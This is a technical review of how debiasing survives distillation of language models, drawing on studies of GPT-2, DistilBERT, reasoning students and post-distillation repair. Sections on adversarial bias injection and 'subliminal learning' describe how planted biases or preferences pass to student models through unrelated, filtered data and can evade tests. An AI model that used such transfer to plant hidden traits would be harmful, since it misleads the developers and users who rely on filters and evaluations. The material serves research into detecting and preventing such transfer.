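A classifier chooses between a few fixed answers, as the debiased text models in the benchmark by Cheng and colleagues do. A generative language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Developers distil such models in three main ways:

- In text distillation, the teacher writes responses to a set of prompts, and the student trains on them as though they were true labels.
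- In logit distillation, the student also learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token at each position.
- In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies next-token probabilities for it.

In all three, the developer chooses the prompts and the models write the rest of the transfer set, so the prompts determine how often the teacher's debiasing affects what the student trains on.

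Suppose an uncorrected teacher continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 90% of the time and "he" 10%, and debiasing makes the two equally likely. A student that starts at 90% has a KL divergence of 0.51 from the debiased teacher at that position. If one position in 10,000 is like this, the difference adds 0.00005 to the average loss per token. Algebra problems may contain no such positions, so a student trained on them would have little to learn the debiasing from. Text distillation gives an even weaker signal, because each response contains one sampled word instead of a probability. In ten responses about nurses, the debiased teacher would write "she" about five times and the uncorrected one about nine.

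Student language models usually start from pretrained weights, so they have stereotypes of their own and will probably keep those that the distillation prompts don't cover. A developer can find useful prompts by running the teacher with and without its debiasing correction and keeping the prompts where its answers differ most.

### Prompts, preferences and counterfactual data

The simplest way to debias a language model is to add an instruction to its prompt, such as not to guess people's gender from their jobs. This leaves the weights unchanged. To distil the debiased behaviour, the developer would record the teacher's responses with the instruction in place, then train the student on those responses with the instruction removed from the prompts, so that the student learns to respond the same way without it.

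No published study seems to have tested this with a debiasing instruction, but Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, studied a similar procedure with other traits. In one experiment, a prompt told the teacher to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, and the teacher then answered ordinary requests. Filters removed answers that referred to the country, but students trained on the remaining answers could still acquire the preference. So a trait that a prompt gave the teacher can become the student's default. Debiasing may be harder to pass on, because the student has to lose an existing habit as well as acquire a new one.

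Preference training makes the model more likely to give whichever of two responses to a prompt people or another model preferred. Training on counterfactual data uses pairs of texts that differ only in the group they mention, such as "She is a mother and works as an engineer" and "He is a father and works as an engineer". Both methods change the teacher's weights, so the correction no longer depends on an instruction. But the correction still appears only in responses that differ from what the original model would have written.

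| Debiasing method | Location of the correction | Evidence from distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instruction | Tests with planted preferences, not debiasing |
| Preference training | The weights | Indirect evidence from reasoning models |
| Counterfactual data | The weights | Tests that swap gendered words during distillation |

An experiment could compare all three methods by applying each to a copy of the same teacher until the copies scored equally on a test of stereotyping. Each copy would then be distilled on two sets of prompts, one about people and their jobs and one about algebra. Students of the uncorrected teacher, distilled on the same prompts, would be the controls. If the prompts matter as much as the loss suggests, students should keep most of each correction when distilled on the first set and little of it when distilled on the second.

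### Early work on gender bias

The first research on this problem used models that are tiny by current standards. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022) distilled the 12-layer GPT-2 small into a six-layer student. They measured gender bias by having each model continue 10,195 sentence openings about professions, such as "A flight nurse is a registered", and counting the continuations with mostly male and mostly female wording. Their equitability score for each group of professions is the smaller count divided by the larger, so 1 means the counts are equal and 0.5 means one is twice the other.

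They made two changes to distillation. The first corrects the teacher's probabilities by combining its predictions for the original text with its predictions for a version with the gendered words swapped. Suppose the teacher gives "nurse" a probability of 0.10 after "She works as a" and 0.01 after "He works as a", and gives "engineer" 0.02 and 0.08. Averaging gives targets of 0.055 for "nurse" and 0.05 for "engineer" after either pronoun. The second change adds the swapped text to the training data. For the results in the table, they took the larger probability for each word instead of averaging, then rescaled. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

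| Model | Average equitability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.561 | 25.2 |
| Student, plain distillation | 0.492 | 40.9 |
| Student, corrected probabilities only | 0.565 | 41.1 |
| Student, swapped text only | 0.748 | 40.9 |
| Student, both changes | 0.901 | 41.7 |
| Released DistilGPT-2, fine-tuned on original and swapped text | 0.869 | 41.6 |

The third row comes closest to plain distillation from a debiased teacher, and its student did only slightly better than the uncorrected teacher. One likely reason is that the other loss term trained the student on the original text, including its gender stereotypes. When Gupta and colleagues used GPT-2 small as both teacher and student, correcting the probabilities alone lowered equitability from 0.561 to 0.489, and they suggest the same explanation. They don't report results for a student trained on corrected probabilities without the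 text loss, but Lee and Lee's results with image classifiers suggest it would do better.

In the last two rows, debiasing during distillation did slightly better than debiasing afterwards, but the margins of error cover only repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs. With GPT-2 small as the student, the order reversed (0.884 and 0.899). So there is little evidence that a developer has to debias during distillation instead of afterwards.

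Gupta and colleagues also tried an earlier method that searches for a phrase to put in front of the prompt. The method raised equitability from 0.561 to 0.839 in GPT-2 small but only from 0.508 to 0.590 in the released DistilGPT-2. A prompt that debiases a large model may not do the same for its student.

The gains in generated text did not extend to other uses of the model. Classifiers trained on the frozen features to predict occupations in Bias in Bios had a gap in true positive rates between men and women of about 0.10 for every model, including the plain student (0.100) and the student with both changes (0.102). The features of the student with both changes also associated male and female names more strongly with career and family words than the plain student's did. This fits the earlier argument that matching outputs need not remove an attribute from a student's features.

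In *Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2022) looked for the causes of the added bias in DistilBERT. They used the Sentence Embedding Association Test (SEAT), which compares how similar the model's representations of male and female words are to its representations of, for example, maths and arts words. A score of zero means no difference. Students with fewer layers had higher scores (r = −0.82), so Ahn and colleagues name limited capacity as one cause.

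The second cause they name is the distillation loss. Without the soft-label term, the average SEAT score fell from 0.992 to 0.670, and the score on general language tasks fell from 76.7 to 75.2. This evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. The six scores reported as averaging 0.670 actually average 0.697, and two of the six tests showed more bias without the term. About three-quarters of the total fall came from one test, which pairs names with maths and arts words.

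They also distilled a teacher whose embeddings had already been debiased. Its student scored 0.836, against 0.992 for the ordinary teacher's student, and bias fell on five of the six tests. This is one of the few direct tests of a debiased language teacher, and it shows that some of the correction survived. But they don't give the teacher's own scores, so readers can't calculate how much of the correction was lost. They also warn that most such methods correct only a special token that represents the whole sentence, whereas DistilBERT's training compares predictions token by token. The student would therefore learn little from such a correction.

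Their own remedy blends the student's input for each gendered word, such as "he", with its input for the counterpart, "she", and blends the teacher's outputs in the same proportion. It did better, at 0.738, with no change in the average score on language tasks.

Hessenthaler, Strubell and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing*, tested whether the loss of fairness appears across several measures. They fine-tuned three BERT teachers on MultiNLI, without debiasing, and distilled them into students with 1 to 12 layers. They measured associations involving gender, race, age and illness, and checked whether the models made stereotyped inferences. For instance, "The physician bought a car" neither implies nor contradicts "The woman bought a car", so the right answer is neutral.

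Students with 6 to 12 layers were often more biased than their teachers, and bias on most tests peaked at four layers. Smaller students were mostly less biased, but they were also much less accurate. Hessenthaler and colleagues suggest limited capacity as the reason, but 12-layer students were as large as their teachers and were still often more biased. This may be partly because those students started from random weights and so lacked BERT's pretraining. The bias scores also varied widely, even among the three teachers, so comparing a single pair of models could easily give the opposite result.

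### Distillation from a reasoning teacher

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often create small ones by training them on a larger model's responses. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, June 2026) tested four such models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, comparing each with the original instruction-tuned model, an ordinary assistant of the same family and size. To measure stereotyping, the researchers asked the models whether they agreed with stereotyped statements and used a language model to judge the final answers.

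On benign prompts, which don't push the model towards bias, distillation raised the average rate of stereotyped responses from 4.91% to 10.50%. Average toxicity rose less, from 17.72% to 20.28%. Results for individual models differ considerably from these averages.

| Student | Stereotyping, original → distilled | Toxicity, original → distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 16% → 39% | 11.9% → 23.3% |
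| Qwen, 7 billion | 2% → 2% | 32.6% → 15.7% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0% → 1% | 8.1% → 19.7% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0% → 0% | 27.4% → 22.4% |

Nearly all the rise in stereotyping comes from the smallest student. Toxicity changed a lot in every model, but the rises and falls almost cancelled out. The published toxicity baseline includes a fifth model that has no distilled counterpart. Without that model, average toxicity is 20.0% before distillation and 20.3% after.

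Small size alone doesn't explain the rise to 39%. Another Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on a different set of reasoning examples, scored 15.6%, about the same as the original. With only one distilled student of this size, it isn't clear whether others would behave the same way.

Kini and colleagues suggest that distillation can pass on or amplify a teacher's biases, but they did not test the teacher, DeepSeek's model. They show that the smallest student stereotypes more than the assistant it might replace, but this doesn't establish that it learned to do so from the teacher. The student may instead have lost the restraint that instruction tuning gives or, if its training began from a model without that tuning, never had it. Training on prompts about maths and code would do little to teach the student that restraint.

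Reasoning itself could also add bias. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes how social bias can build up over a chain of reasoning steps, although the length of the chain predicts bias poorly. Testing the teacher, and the student with its reasoning turned off, would help separate these explanations.

Students can end up more biased than their teachers. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, found that a bias planted in a teacher appeared in 69.4% of the teacher's responses and 76.9% of the student's.

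### Traits passed through unrelated data

Distillation can transmit a trait even when the prompts never mention it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this effect subliminal learning. For example, a teacher that prefers owls generates sequences of numbers, and a filter removes any response that contains anything else. A student trained on the numbers may then name the owl as its favourite animal. The effect appeared when teacher and student had the same initial weights but not when they came from different models. Cloud and colleagues theorise that when both start from the same weights, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, even if the outputs are unrelated to the trait.

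Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much shared weights matter. They used versions of Pythia, a small language model, that differ in their initial weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They counted a run as successful if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Shared by teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs |
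|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect can occur without shared weights, but it is then usually very small. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. But *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that social bias passed through unrelated text to students from three different model families, so using a student from a different family does not reliably prevent bias from transferring.

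A student built on the same base model as the teacher is the riskier choice if the teacher may have biases that nobody has tested for, and filtering the training text may not help. The same effect might pass a debiasing correction to a student whose prompts never exercise it, but this is speculative, because the experiments planted preferences and did not remove stereotypes. The effect would also be weak in most compression, where the student is smaller than the teacher. Between Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, 18% of Tang and colleagues' runs succeeded, with a median rise of 1.9 points.

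A student that copies some of its teacher's layers shares weights with the teacher despite being smaller. *FairDistillation* (2022), which uses equality rules to correct the teacher's word predictions, instead starts the student from random weights to avoid passing on unwanted correlations.

How the student is trained also matters, though researchers disagree on the details. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes subliminal learning to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the student's weights. With LoRA, additions of intermediate size transmitted traits best.

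Feng and colleagues dispute that last result. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each size, the smallest additions transmitted traits most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully trained student. Full training could also transmit the trait but needed far more data. Penalties that limit how much the weights can change also strengthened the effect. A developer therefore can't rely on light fine-tuning to keep a teacher's hidden biases out of the student.

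A test can also miss a trait if it doesn't use the system prompt, or standing instruction, from training. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the training system prompt but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, not far above the original model's 8.9%. Tests of a debiased student should therefore include the system prompts from both training and deployment.

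Soft labels can also contain information about words that never appear in the text. Tang and colleagues removed animal words from the prompts and from the student's writing, but the teacher's probabilities still favoured its preferred animal. When they left ten animals' names out of the loss, transmission of the preference dropped sharply. A correction to the teacher's probabilities for "he" and "she" could likewise reach the student through positions where either word was possible but neither appeared. This is a reason to prefer logit distillation to text distillation when the teacher is debiased.

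### Repair after distillation

A developer who receives a finished student often has neither the teacher nor the original transfer set. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a correction that needs neither. It works as follows:

1. Collect prompts, each with a desired and an undesired response.
2. Choose some general text as a proxy for the missing transfer set.
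3. Use the proxy text to estimate how changes in the weights would affect the student's existing predictions.
4. Adjust the weights to favour the desired responses, with smaller changes in directions that would disturb those predictions more.

In symbols, the new weights are

θ_new = θ − β (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L

The loss L falls as the student comes to prefer the desired responses, and ∇L is its gradient. The matrix G contains the estimates from step 3, so multiplying by the inverse shrinks the changes that would do the most damage. The constant λ keeps the calculation stable, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the size of the update.

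Shubham and colleagues tested the method on distilled GPT-2 models with up to 760 million parameters and distilled Qwen models with up to 1.2 billion. The log-odds of undesirable behaviour improved by 5% to 9% for ethics and 2% to 6% for truthfulness, while perplexity rose by at most 1.6%. Percentage changes in log-odds are hard to interpret, but the largest truthfulness gain, from 5.25 to 4.93, cut the odds by about a quarter. If positive values mean that the student favours the false answer, as the scale suggests, the student still favoured it after the repair.

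The published tables contain no teacher scores, so they don't show whether distillation caused the problems or how much of any loss the method recovered. They also don't compare the method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same response pairs.

Shubham and colleagues did not test their method on social bias. It could use pairs of stereotyped and neutral answers, but its proxy text would have to cover the groups at risk, because the method protects only predictions that the text elicits. For gender bias, Gupta and colleagues' simpler repair has more direct support. It fine-tunes the finished student on original and gender-swapped text, though they did not test whether this also made the model fairer as a classifier.
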